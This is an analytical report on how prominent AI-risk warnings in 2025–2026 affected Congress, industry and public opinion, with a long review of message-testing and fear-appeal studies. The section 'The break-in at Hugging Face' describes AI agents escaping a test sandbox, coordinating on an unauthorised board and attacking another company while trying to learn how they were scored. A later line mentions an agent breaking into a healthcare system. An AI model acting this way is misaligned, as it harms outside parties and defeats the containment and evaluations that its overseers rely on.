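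In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which they argue that any superintelligence built with today's methods would kill everyone on Earth. The book's influence is easier to trace than that of most warnings because it convinced Texas congressman Greg Casar, who introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act with Senator Bernie Sanders a year later. According to Common Dreams, the bill would prohibit the development and use of superintelligence, pause other advanced AI work until federal safety rules exist, and create a cabinet-level agency to oversee AI. Anyone caught developing superintelligence could face 20 years in prison, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed*.

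Congress has not passed Sanders's bill. He will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress in January, and International Business Times UK's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* reports that he plans to. Members introduce thousands of bills in each Congress, and most never become law, so his bill is evidence that a book can give a politician a cause, but not yet that a book can change the law.

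In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published another statement, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely, and strong public support. Its signatories included Hinton, Bengio, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist. The breadth of that list may have been the statement's main achievement. In September 2026 Bannon and Sanders, who agree on very little, headlined the same Washington forum on controlling AI, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. The statement doesn't fully explain their joint appearance, since both men had their own reasons to distrust technology companies.

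Searches for "AI regulation" jumped in August 2025 because of stories about suicides linked to chatbots, above all the death of a boy called Adam Raine, and not because of a warning by anyone prominent.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

An event in July 2026 was much closer to what the warnings had described. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of a large group of AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's computers. Neither company knew at first what had happened, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible.

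An investigation published on 26 August by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. OpenAI had supposedly isolated the agents from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to work out how the test would score them.

The attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but the agents' behavior frightened Amodei. He describes them as a "fanatically devoted collective" that attacked targets unrelated to its task and whose members sacrificed themselves for the success of the group. He worries that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could build a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, covering the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. His company builds such systems, and his forecast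 assumes that progress stays as fast as he says it has become.

### September 2026

Employees of AI companies published an open letter titled *Pacing the Frontier* in July, the month of the break-in. The warnings that drew the most attention came in the second week of September, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic because he feared AI could wipe out humanity. The Straits Times reports that Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic scientist, publicly supported him and put the chance of that happening within the next decade at more than 10%.

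In *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, Solender (2026) described the effect on Capitol Hill that same week. One House Democrat told him, "We should absolutely act, and act with urgency."

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, so they can check whether the companies keep their safety promises. Anthropic immediately committed to doing this. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on limits to the speed of progress, with help from their governments. He wanted those governments to seek an understanding with authoritarian ones as well. He did not ask anyone to stop training models.

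Dario Amodei's rivals were surprisingly quick to endorse his idea of pacing AI development. "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," Sam Altman said, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also expressed support, and that OpenAI promised to let evaluators in too.

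Some prominent people in AI have disputed the warnings. According to the public-affairs broadcaster TVW, Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, thinks fears of an unstoppable AI are overblown and the biggest danger is a few companies controlling the AI that people get their information from. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, has called the fears a distraction, though Tom's Hardware also quotes him as saying that labs with unsafe models would have to shut down.

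### What the polls show

The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports on a Politico survey of 2,064 adults that began the day after Amodei's essay. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) covers a survey from later that week, and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) appeared at the end of the month. The table also includes a Reuters/Ipsos poll.

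| Poll and date (September 2026) | Reported by | Selected results | Earlier result to compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico, 13–15 | The Blaze | 63% see at least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity; 48% want a pause, 31% do not | – |
| CBS News/YouGov, 16–18 | CBS News | Most worry that AI models will harm people on their own; very few want AI stopped completely | – |
| Reuters/Ipsos, four days to 20 | The Straits Times | 39% say AI is having a negative impact on society; 55% say slowing down would be good, 13% bad | Negative impact: 36% in August |
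| Quinnipiac, published 30 | Quinnipiac University Poll | 73% are concerned about a threat to human survival; 86% support independent safety standards | – |

The last column matters most, and it is nearly empty. The best comparison comes from Reuters/Ipsos, which asked the same question in August and September. The share who saw a negative impact rose by three points to its highest level since the question was first asked in March. But the September sample had only 1,277 people, and if the August one was about as large, chance alone could produce a gap of nearly four points. The break-in had also been public for weeks by August, so the comparison would miss any earlier effect. The AP-NORC poll at the end of the month didn't show a clear rise in concern since February either.

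The warnings did reach people. In the same poll, 69% said they had followed the news of AI companies calling for a slowdown. People overstate how closely they follow the news, but even half that figure would be remarkable for a dispute about the speed of industrial research. It would also be hard to reconcile with how little the 2023 warnings affected search data. The pollster David Shor also found that AI was rising quickly as a priority, though from a low base. So the September warnings seem to have raised attention more than they changed opinions, much as research on news coverage would predict.

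Many of the people who heard the warnings drew their own conclusions. In both the CBS News and the Quinnipiac surveys, Americans worried more about people using AI to harm others than about AI acting on its own. Respondents to CBS News also tended to think that the United States must develop AI faster than China, which is hard to reconcile with their wish to slow it down. Politico found little difference between the parties on the danger, with 17% of voters on each side thinking that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. But 58% of voters on the left favoured a pause, compared with 44% on the right.

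### How governments answered

Trump refused to slow down AI development. He said that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto, and he argues that a slowdown would give China the advantage. He had already signed orders to limit state regulation of AI and chosen a voluntary arrangement in which intelligence agencies screen new models before release, as TVW explains. The AP-NORC poll found that 67% of adults disapproved of his handling of AI, the Los Angeles Times reports.

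China's reaction was just as cool. Along with his call, Amodei had demanded tighter controls on advanced chip sales to China, and the state-run newspaper Global Times treated the whole proposal as an attempt to hold China back and preserve an American monopoly.

Even so, on 29 September Trump signed an accord with Altman, Amodei, Musk, Huang, Sundar Pichai of Google and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes it as voluntary. Companies are to have internal and outside auditors assess their safety, and the text allows for later regulation, while Trump talks of "self-policing".

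The accord is the official act that most resembles what the warnings asked for. It came 17 days after Amodei's essay, and Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the accord recommends steps similar to his embedded evaluators. Trump had just rejected a slowdown, and he would probably not have gathered six company heads around such a document if several of them had not spent the month calling for restraint. But the accord also gave him an answer to people demanding a law, and it may have made a law seem less urgent to some Republicans.

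Altman and Amodei presented their case to the United Nations Security Council on 23 September. In the same week, Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed to set up a hotline for AI incidents. The Council briefing is very unlikely to have caused this agreement, because governments prepare the results of a state visit well in advance, but earlier warnings and the break-in may have helped to put AI on the agenda.

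Kokotajlo testified at a Senate hearing on 30 September (Kokotajlo, 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). He put the chance that companies automate all AI research by the end of 2028 at about 50%, and warned that they would then have swarms hundreds of times larger than the one that attacked Hugging Face. Readers of his 2025 scenario had to imagine such an attack, but he could now cite a real one. Any law was still a long way off, and the House had gone into recess until after the elections.

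### November and December 2026

The autumn's warnings continued after the elections. Hinton also briefed Congress, and said it had "maybe a year" left to act. Expansión's *No deberíamos aceptar que el control de la sociedad pase a manos* (2026) reports that on 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that the labs agree on common limits tied to how well researchers can understand and supervise their models.

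Hours later, Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's superintelligence division, wrote that superintelligence was arriving and that humanity could hardly expect to control AI that improves itself without limits. TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quotes him as calling it lazy to assume that superintelligence is inevitable and that the only task is to make it safe.

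An event prompted this warning too. Two days earlier, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had announced that he and the company's Claude model had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem unsolved for well over a century. Common Dreams called the claim unverified, but The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* says that the proof had passed several computer checks and that independent mathematicians considered it almost certainly valid.

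Wang's post drew immediate responses from politicians who already wanted strict rules. Sanders and Representative Yassamin Ansari both called for a pause and a ban on superintelligence. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, objected that Wang had not said Meta would slow down or that governments should make it do so. Wang replied that Meta had delayed its Muse model for months over safety, and that Zuckerberg wanted all labs to devote most of their computing power to customers rather than to self-improving AI. According to ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026), he also conceded that other lab leaders had already said much of what he wrote. There is no sign so far that the post changed anyone's policy, including Meta's.

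*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 24 November 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources who said that the gap between AI's power and human control over it was widening dangerously fast. Tom's Hardware adds that some employees argued that their companies should keep the newest models for internal use only, and others argued that development should stop immediately.

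Six days later, Amodei announced more concrete changes than had followed any other warning. Anthropic had put off the start of training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It would also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the state of the art before using it in research on making later models more capable. The aim is to stop each new model from immediately speeding up work on its successor. Amodei himself recommends waiting 60 to 90 days, as Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* points out.

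The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström considers the slowdown inadequate. In September he had compared Amodei to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 50 when he ought to stop. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) revises the second figure to 85. Häggström supposes that six more generations of Claude might separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the most dangerous capabilities, in which case the waits would add up to 84 days. Anthropic says that the rule is an experiment and that it may lengthen the wait. Global News reports that staff used the training delay to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in the company's systems.

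Sanders told the Senate on 2 December that AI was a "national emergency". He said he was no expert and asked colleagues to listen to those who were, quoting Hinton, Bengio, Amodei and Musk. According to Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'*, he also listed recent disruptions to banking and air travel, and an OpenAI agent's break-in to Australia's healthcare system. Two days later, the Associated Press still expected Democrats to struggle to pass new rules in the next Congress.

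### What can speech take credit for?

Comparing 2023 with 2026 suggests that prominent warnings achieve little by themselves. The CAIS statement carried far more famous names than Coxon's resignation, and the message was much the same. Yet no lab slowed down in 2023, while in 2026 the heads of several competing labs endorsed a slowdown within days. The main change by 2026 was in the circumstances. AI systems could do far more, OpenAI's agents had attacked a real company, and an election was two months away. Another difference that may matter is that Coxon gave up his job to speak.

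Accounts conflict on why Amodei wrote his essay. The Blaze says that warnings from Anthropic's current and former staff prompted it. Amodei instead cites the break-in at Hugging Face and the speed of AI progress since the summer, now that AI helps to build its successors. An executive has an obvious motive not to admit that an employee's resignation pushed him to act, but some independent evidence supports his account. Altman said that pacing had been a main topic of discussion at OpenAI "in recent weeks", which suggests that industry leaders were discussing the idea before Coxon resigned. METR has since found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, so Amodei's point about the speed of progress had a factual basis.

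There is better evidence that the July letter influenced the essay than that Coxon did. Amodei used the letter's title for his own plan and linked to its website. This shows that he got the phrase from the letter, though he may have formed the opinion on his own.

Coxon's influence is more visible in Congress. Solender dates the panic there to the week Coxon resigned, although Hugging Face had disclosed the attack nearly two months earlier and METR's report had been out for two weeks. That timing suggests that his resignation alarmed members in a way the technical report had not. It isn't conclusive, because Congress is usually away in August, so members would have been less likely to react to the report when it appeared.

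The delay in training at Anthropic raises a different possibility, that a public warning can commit the person who makes it to acting on it. Amodei says the delay "was not due to any safety or security incidents". If that is right, the break-in explains the delay only indirectly. Once he had said publicly that companies must slow down, continuing at full speed would have damaged his credibility with his staff and with regulators. A company that only wanted publicity could have found a less expensive way to get it than delaying its next model, which weakens some critics' claim that the warnings were marketing before Anthropic's sale of shares in November.

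The evidence that warnings influenced votes on data centres is much weaker. Giella (2026) reports in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* that voters passed 46 of 47 measures restricting data centres in the midterms. Sanders cites those results to support his proposed ban on superintelligence, but most people already opposed having a data centre near them by May, before either the break-in or the September warnings.

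The warnings and the incidents reinforced each other. Few people outside the industry could have explained why it mattered that software had broken out of a test to find out how it was being scored. Amodei notes that it would be easy to dismiss the incident or blame it on one careless company. It took people with standing in the field to present it as a sign of something worse, and they needed the incident in order to be believed. Alberto credits both, saying that Coxon took safety concerns into the mainstream and the hacks made them real.

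## Which messages change minds or lead people to act?

The warnings of 2026 came amid so much other news that nobody can tell from events alone which messages had an effect. This is easier to study with message tests, in which researchers show people a text, script or talk about AI risk and record how they respond. The better tests compare them with similar people who saw something else. A test may measure which message people prefer, how much a message changes their beliefs, or what they do next, and a message that does well on one of these measures can do badly on another.

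### A ranking of eighteen messages

The Seismic Foundation's advice to talk about jobs and children rather than extinction rests partly on a test it ran with Blue State, a campaign agency, on 20 and 21 October 2025. Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to know which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. They recruited 1,063 Americans through five online panels and weighted the answers by gender, age, region, education and 2024 vote.

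The method was MaxDiff, short for maximum difference scaling. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the messages, chosen at random, and the person picked the most and least compelling. MaxDiff forces people to choose between messages, whereas some people give everything a nine when pollsters ask for marks out of ten.

With 1,063 people answering 15 questions each, the test produced 15,945 choice sets. Each set contained four messages, which makes 63,780 showings, so each of the 18 messages appeared about 3,540 times. The simplest way to score a message is:

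score = (best picks − worst picks) ÷ showings

If people chose at random, they would pick a message as best in a quarter of its showings, about 885 times, and as worst equally often, giving it a score of 0. A message picked as best 1,200 times and as worst 600 times would score about +0.17. With so many showings, chance alone would rarely move a score by much more than 0.02, so the test ranks these 18 messages quite precisely.

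Jobs had the highest average of the six themes. The three messages about children also did very well, with little difference between them. Weapons of mass destruction ranked in the middle, helped by Trump voters and the oldest respondents. People were more likely to reject messages on inequality, mental health and existential risk, and existential risk had the lowest average. According to the paper's abstract, existential risk came last in every demographic group, but in the detailed results it was last or second-to-last in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

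The ranking is much better evidence about these 18 messages than about the six themes, because three messages are a small sample of what anyone could say about a theme such as extinction or jobs. For example, one of the three mental health messages quoted someone whose AI therapist had made them doubt what was real. Respondents disliked it so much that it lowered the whole theme's average, which would otherwise have been zero.

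The scores are also not evidence that any of the sentences changed a belief. Trippenbach and colleagues did not compare people's views before and after reading, and they had no comparison group who read nothing. Every choice set adds one best pick and one worst pick, so the 18 scores always average zero. They could have been exactly the same whether every message had doubled people's concern about AI or none had affected it.

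A score can also hide how divided people are. A message with 1,000 best picks and 1,000 worst picks scores zero, and so does one with 100 of each. Most campaigners looking for volunteers would prefer the first, because many people feel strongly about it.

The test also didn't require anyone to sign or write anything, and Seismic's focus groups give a reason to doubt that the winning theme would lead people to do so. Participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw the threat to their own job as a political issue. They often thought it was up to them to retrain.

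The test took place nine months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and rankings can change quickly. Blue Rose Research's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026) used MaxDiff to rank national issues rather than messages. In March 2026, AI ranked 30th of 40 issues but was rising faster than any other. By September it ranked 22nd of 39, according to David Shor, who runs the firm.

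### Famous names or a real incident

A dial test can track people's reactions through a whole argument, which is useful because they seldom hear a warning as a single sentence. Members of a focus group turn a dial up or down as they listen to a script, then discuss it. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of dial tests, on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August 2026, with groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women.

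The July script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run companies that make the technology, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. After more details of the break-in at Hugging Face came out, the writers replaced the three names with a simple account of the incident for the August script. Most participants had never heard of it, and many were horrified. Dangers that had sounded like conjecture in July now seemed plausible to both liberals and conservatives.

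The script that worked made its case in this order:

1. Problems people already see: lost jobs, data centres, harm to children, dehumanisation and loss of privacy.
2. The break-in at Hugging Face, as a sign of problems that are emerging now.
3. Future dangers: people using AI to cause a catastrophe or to control others, and AI itself becoming a threat.
4. Specific rules that the government could adopt.

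Engagious had expected to need the first step, to gain the audience's trust before raising anything strange, though not the second. The script follows Seismic's advice by opening with jobs and children, but then moves to the subject that Seismic tells campaigners to avoid. Experiments with headlines in Zurich suggest that raising this subject need not distract people from present harms.

The fourth step contained six measures. The Department of Energy would test AI systems, and companies would need to report worrying incidents and have a "kill switch" for a crisis. The United States would tighten controls on chip exports, states could pass their own safety laws if Congress did nothing, and residents would get more say over data centres. Participants had supported all six in July, whether or not they worried about a catastrophe. A campaigner who only wants these laws may therefore not need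 to convince anyone that AI could end humanity.

Conservatives and liberals had different reservations about regulation. Conservatives distrusted bureaucracy and preferred specific measures to "more regulation" in general. Some of the conservative men worried that American rules would not restrain China, and most of those men supported a binding international agreement. Some liberals expected companies to ignore the rules or the government to enforce them badly.

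These tests are useful for generating ideas but provide weak evidence. Engagious does not name the client or say how many people took part. Eight groups of about ten would be typical for such a project, so there may have been fewer than a hundred participants. The writers also changed several things between the rounds. They acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction, and they replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which had been poorly received, with the claim that it is dehumanising. Some of the improvement may have come from those changes, but the tests can't show how much because no group heard the August script without the Hugging Face story.

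Participants also heard an optimistic script about AI and did not believe its promises about health, food and the economy. But the firm, which was trying to find a convincing case for safety rules, admits that the optimistic script contained many weak arguments, and AI companies could afford to write a better one.

Leaving out the author's name is another way to separate a warning from its author. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, from the Institute for Family Studies, reports a test in which American voters read quotations about AI without knowing who said them. They agreed most with one from Pope Leo, followed by one from Senator Josh Hawley. The test measured agreement rather than changes in opinion, so the voters may already have held these views.

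### Fear and belief in a remedy

Trippenbach and colleagues offer a psychological reason for avoiding talk of extinction. According to terror management theory, reminders of death make people defensive, so they dismiss the reminder and hold more tightly to what they already believe. A message that everyone will die would then provoke the dismissal it was meant to overcome. The theory comes from research on other subjects, and Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence that it applies to AI.

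An older experiment comes close to testing it. A master's student at Oxford, who posted her results on the Effective Altruism Forum as Johanna, randomly divided 1,200 Americans into four groups. One was a control group, and the other three each read a different version of an article explaining that AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. One version focused on the dangers, one emphasised promising work to reduce them, and one moved from fear to hope.

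The frightening article raised people's estimates of existential risk the most. On a scale from 1 to 7, 9% of its readers chose 7 (extremely high), compared with 2% of the control group, and the share who chose 1 was a third of the control group's. So most readers did not simply dismiss the message. But they found the article less credible than the others, which reduced its effect.

All three articles increased support for a federal agency that would regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Average support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, but the differences between the three articles were small enough to be due to chance. The data therefore don't support the claim, made in an automatic summary under the post, that hope creates more support for regulation. Readers were more likely to support regulation if they felt afraid or if they thought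 it would work, and the hopeful article encouraged the belief that it would work. The frightening article was the most effective at increasing support for a six-month pause in AI development.

Johanna asks readers to treat the results with caution, because she tested many things without firm hypotheses. Each tone had only one article, so some other difference between the articles could explain the results. She assigned the articles at random but could not do the same with feelings or beliefs, so people who already trusted regulators may have been more likely both to think that regulation works and to support it.

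Still, the pattern fits decades of research on fear appeals, messages that try to change behaviour by frightening people. In the 1990s the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed that people facing a threat ask whether it is serious and likely to affect them, and whether they can do anything about it. If both answers are yes, they try to reduce the danger. If the threat seems serious but the remedy seems useless or out of reach, they try to reduce their fear instead, by avoiding the subject or deciding that the warning is exaggerated.

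In an experiment at Yale in the 1960s, Howard Leventhal and his colleagues gave students leaflets about tetanus, some much more gruesome than others. The gruesome leaflets strengthened students' intention to get vaccinated but did not lead to more vaccinations. About 28% of students got the injection when they also received a campus map marking the health centre and a request to plan a time to go, compared with 3% of those who only read a leaflet. Some fear still seemed necessary, because students who got the map without a leaflet about the danger did not go. The main comparison had only about 30 students in each group.

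*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum et al., 2015) pooled experiments, mostly on health, with more than 27,000 people in total. Frightening messages worked better than milder ones on average, and better still when they included advice on what to do. The analysis found no circumstances in which fear reliably backfired, which counts against the prediction that people will reject any message about death.

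But an ordinary person cannot remove the danger of AI the way an injection removes the danger of tetanus. At most, they can ask a politician to support a law that might reduce it. To feel that this remedy works, they have to believe the politician will listen, the law will pass and companies will obey it. The liberals in the August dial tests who doubted that anyone would enforce the rules lacked the last of these beliefs.

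Frightening texts about AI can weaken people's confidence in safety testing. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, questioned Americans between January and May 2026, before and after they read a packet of articles. The 97 people whose packet described severe dangers from AI came to view its effect on society more negatively. They also became less confident that testing can make AI systems safe, although testing is the first thing that many proposed laws would require. The evidence for both changes was strong. For the change in confidence in testing, the Bayes factor was about 37, meaning that the data were about 37 times as probable if opinions had shifted as if they had not.

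The packet had less effect than its contents would suggest. Hou and colleagues tracked 13 measures, and only these two clearly changed. Three showed little or no change, and the other eight were inconclusive. The inconclusive measures included agreement that humans could lose control of AI, which was close to the packet's main subject. The method may partly explain that result, because people answered different questions about control before and after reading, so a modest change would have been easy to miss.

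The study's main purpose was to test whether describing AI in human terms affects readers' views. Another 718 people read neutral articles about chatbots or recommendation systems that either made the technology seem to think and decide like a person or described it in mechanical terms. The wording made little or no difference to their views. Trippenbach and colleagues likewise found that a message's theme mattered more than its tactic, such as telling a story or appealing to what most people think. Writers may not need to worry much about whether to say that a model "knows" something, at least for the effect of a single reading.

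### How far do beliefs move?

Wilson gave 100 Americans one of four texts on AI risk, which took about three minutes to read, and then asked whether their views had changed. 79% said they were more concerned, and about as many said they had become more supportive of regulation. A story about gradually losing control did best and an explanation of how AI pursues its goals did worst, but with only 25 readers per text, the differences could easily be chance. The answers may also be biased, because Wilson recruited a fifth of the participants from friends and family, and even strangers who have just read a warning can guess which answer the researcher wants.

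Asking people for the same estimate before and after reading gives much smaller effects. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four polls with about 570 people in all. Respondents first estimated the probability that very advanced AI would lead to human extinction or leave humanity substantially disempowered. They then read one argument about the danger, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the probability again.

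In the main poll of 500 people, 65% did not change their answer, 20% raised it and 15% lowered it. The average answer rose about 1.3 percentage points from 24%. If the arguments had no effect and people's answers changed only at random, a split at least as uneven as 20 to 15 would still occur in about 1 in 17 polls of this size.

Counterarguments made far more difference. In the first, much smaller poll, each argument appeared with objections listed beneath it. Of 40 people, 21 lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 did not change it. Many of those who became less worried had just called the argument fairly compelling. When AI Impacts removed the objections, estimates rose slightly on average. These were separate polls, not a single randomised experiment, but the reversal is a reason for caution about every other test described here. Almost all of them presented the case for concern without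 objections, which a company spokesperson or a sceptical professor will usually supply in public debate.

AI Impacts also included a fake argument that was supposedly about how AI might threaten humanity but was only about how AI could contribute a lot to making music. It was the third worst of the eleven arguments at raising people's estimates of doom, but people rated it the third most compelling. One participant rated a genuine argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their estimate of doom from 26% to zero. If people can find an argument compelling without believing its conclusion more strongly, anyone who chooses a message only by how compelling people find it may choose the wrong one.

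The arguments that raised estimates of AI risk most were about human activity getting out of control: people with dangerous aims, very destructive tools and change too fast to manage. Arguments about AI as a new species or a hostile agent raised them less. With only about 45 people per argument, the exact ranking is unreliable.

An appeal to expert opinion came last, and a reader of the post noticed a simpler explanation than people ignoring experts. The argument cited experts who put the chance of extinction at, for example, 5%, while the average participant had started at 24%. Participants who started higher than the experts had good reason to lower their estimates. So the result, which looks bad for open letters, may even show that people listen to experts.

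A longer, more interactive event can do more to change minds. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He then discussed it for about 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, a physicist who raised common objections, and took questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers of 89 people, about half of those present, who completed a survey both before and after the event. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or similar disempowerment, if companies carried on largely unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%.

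That jump exaggerates how much the audience's views changed. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and Kestin and Soares reported the median as the midpoint of the range the middle person picked. If a few people near the middle move up one range, the median jumps 20 points. The mean rose only about six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of the audience did not change their answer.

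| How much people had heard about the subject before | People | Higher estimate | Same | Lower estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |
| Everyone, including one person who had heard nothing | 89 | 33% | 61% | 7% | +6 points |

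Newcomers changed their views the most, probably because people who already knew the arguments had less to learn. Of the ten self-described experts, none became more worried and two became less worried, but two people are too few to support any theory about experts.

The audience was far from typical. It had chosen to spend an evening on a book with an alarming title, and its median estimate before the talk was 50%, compared with the 5% that AI researchers gave in a 2023 survey. Only the Harvard audience had to assume that companies would face little interference, but that difference in wording is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The study also had no comparison group, and the speaker was one of its two authors. People who had just applauded him may have felt some pressure to agree, even anonymously. The results suggest that an hour with a well-prepared advocate, with real objections included,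 can noticeably shift the views of interested newcomers. By contrast, AI Impacts' readers had only one written argument, in most cases without any objections.

### Do the effects last, and do people act?

None of these tests followed up with participants weeks later. That matters because surveys of *The Day After* and *An Inconvenient Truth* found that the intentions both films produced often did not lead to action. People who read a short text about AI also read many other things that month, so some of the change measured a minute after reading probably fades within days.

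The evidence on action is just as thin. In the Oxford experiment, people who read either the frightening or the hopeful article rated themselves more likely to look for more information or discuss AI risk within six months than the control group did. The effects were small, and nobody checked whether participants actually did so.

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) measures people's real political behaviour, as well as their attitudes, after a conversation with an AI system, and finds sizeable effects on behaviour. It studies persuasion by AI rather than warnings about AI, and a conversation can answer a person's objections in a way that an article cannot. But the paper also cites research on other subjects in which effects on attitudes and effects on behaviour did not always match. A message about AI risk may therefore raise people's estimate of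 the danger without leading them to act, or get people who are already convinced to act without changing their beliefs.

More tests are coming, but they may not fill this gap. Associated Press' *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda* (2026) reports that Tomorrow Together, a Democratic group that spent $6.5 million in the midterms on candidates who wanted more AI regulation, is starting a $1.1 million research programme on how to talk to voters about AI. Its chief program officer expects the answer to be "critical to winning people's votes", but a message can win votes for a Democrat without changing what anyone thinks about AI.

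The same objection came up in March, when ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) attacked a Blue Rose Research report on AI and the cost of living. ITIF, a think tank that usually opposes heavy regulation of technology, pointed out that the report's last slide gave the aim as finding language that "increases support for Democrats". The top-scoring language is therefore the best for that purpose, and a campaign that needs Republican senators should be wary of borrowing it, even though the aim does not make the numbers wrong.

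### Why the favourite message may not be the most persuasive

Despite their different methods, the tests agree on several points. People respond better to dangers they can picture. Jobs and children ranked above extinction, the story of a real break-in worked with conservatives where three famous names had failed, and AI Impacts' readers were swayed more by arguments about human misuse than by arguments about hostile machines. Most people do not change their beliefs after a single message, and those who do change them only a little. It is also easier to get people to support specific rules than to believe in catastrophe. In the dial tests people supported such rules from the start, and in the Oxford experiment all three articles increased support, including the one that frightened people least.

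Extinction ranked last of the six themes Seismic tested, yet articles about existential risk raised both concern and support for regulation in the Oxford experiment. The two results are compatible because Seismic compared the message with five other themes, while the Oxford experiment compared it with a control group.

A popular message may persuade few people because so many already agree with it. In Gallup's 2026 survey, 79% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, while Seismic and others put concern about losing control of AI at around 60%. As an illustration, if a message on either subject convinced one in ten of the people who do not yet share the worry, the jobs message would raise concern by about two percentage points and the control message by about four. The jobs message would probably still score higher in a MaxDiff test, because more people would recognise their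 own view in it.

That familiarity still has some value, because campaigners also want people to put AI ahead of other problems. A message about people's own jobs may achieve that better than one about superintelligence, even if it teaches them nothing. But the ranking cannot confirm this either, because Seismic did not ask whether reading about jobs made AI a higher priority for anyone. People who find the jobs message most compelling may worry about jobs rather than AI, and vote for whoever promises to protect jobs.

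## Who is believed, and who has the background for this work?

Most message tests show people a text without naming a speaker. Outside these tests, warnings always come from somebody, and listeners judge that person as well as the message.

A communicator can bring three things to this work. The first is credibility on the subject, meaning that people have good reason to think the speaker understands AI. The second is the trust of an existing audience, such as a doctor's patients. The third is professional skill, such as making a video that people watch to the end, getting a story into the news or working out which committee members might switch their votes. Few people have all three because people acquire them in different careers. A researcher who has spent fifteen years on neural networks, for example, has had little time to build an audience.

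Carl Sagan, who warned of nuclear winter, was unusual in being both a working planetary scientist and an experienced public communicator. His television series *Cosmos* had given him a huge audience and a lot of practice. But his fame may have hurt his standing among scientists. In 1992 members of the US National Academy of Sciences voted against admitting him, and some colleagues blamed his popular work.

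### Whom people say they trust

In late May 2026, Morning Consult asked Americans how much they trusted various groups to make decisions about AI (Washington AI Network, *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide*, 2026).

| Group | Trust to make decisions about AI |
|---|---|
| Independent scientists | 54% "a lot" or "some" |
| The general public | 47% |
| State governments | 41% |
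| Congress | 36% |
| Heads of AI companies | 13% "a lot"; 34% "not at all" |

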